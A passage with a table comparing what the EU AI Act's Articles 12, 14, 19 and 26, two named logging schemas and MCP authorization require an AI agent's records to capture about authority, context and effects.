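The table compares what the more detailed rules and proposals ask for. The agencies' call for visibility doesn't single out authority, context or effects.

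| Instrument | Binding? | Authority | Context | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Names of people who verify biometric matches; no general field | Database and matching inputs for biometrics; no general field | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, without a list |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same systems and dates | People able to override and stop the system | Enough information to interpret the output | Ability to reverse the output, but no record of effects |
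| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Same systems and dates | No added log fields | No added log fields | No added log fields; existing logs kept for at least six months |
| Chu's schema | No | People and organisations involved, and who sanctioned the class of action | Hashes of the input, memories and tool outputs | Only whether the action is reversible |
| MCP authorization | No legal force | Access to a server | Not covered | Not covered |
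| Das's draft | No | Permission for one exact call | Source of the instruction, if the software supplies it | The tool's result |
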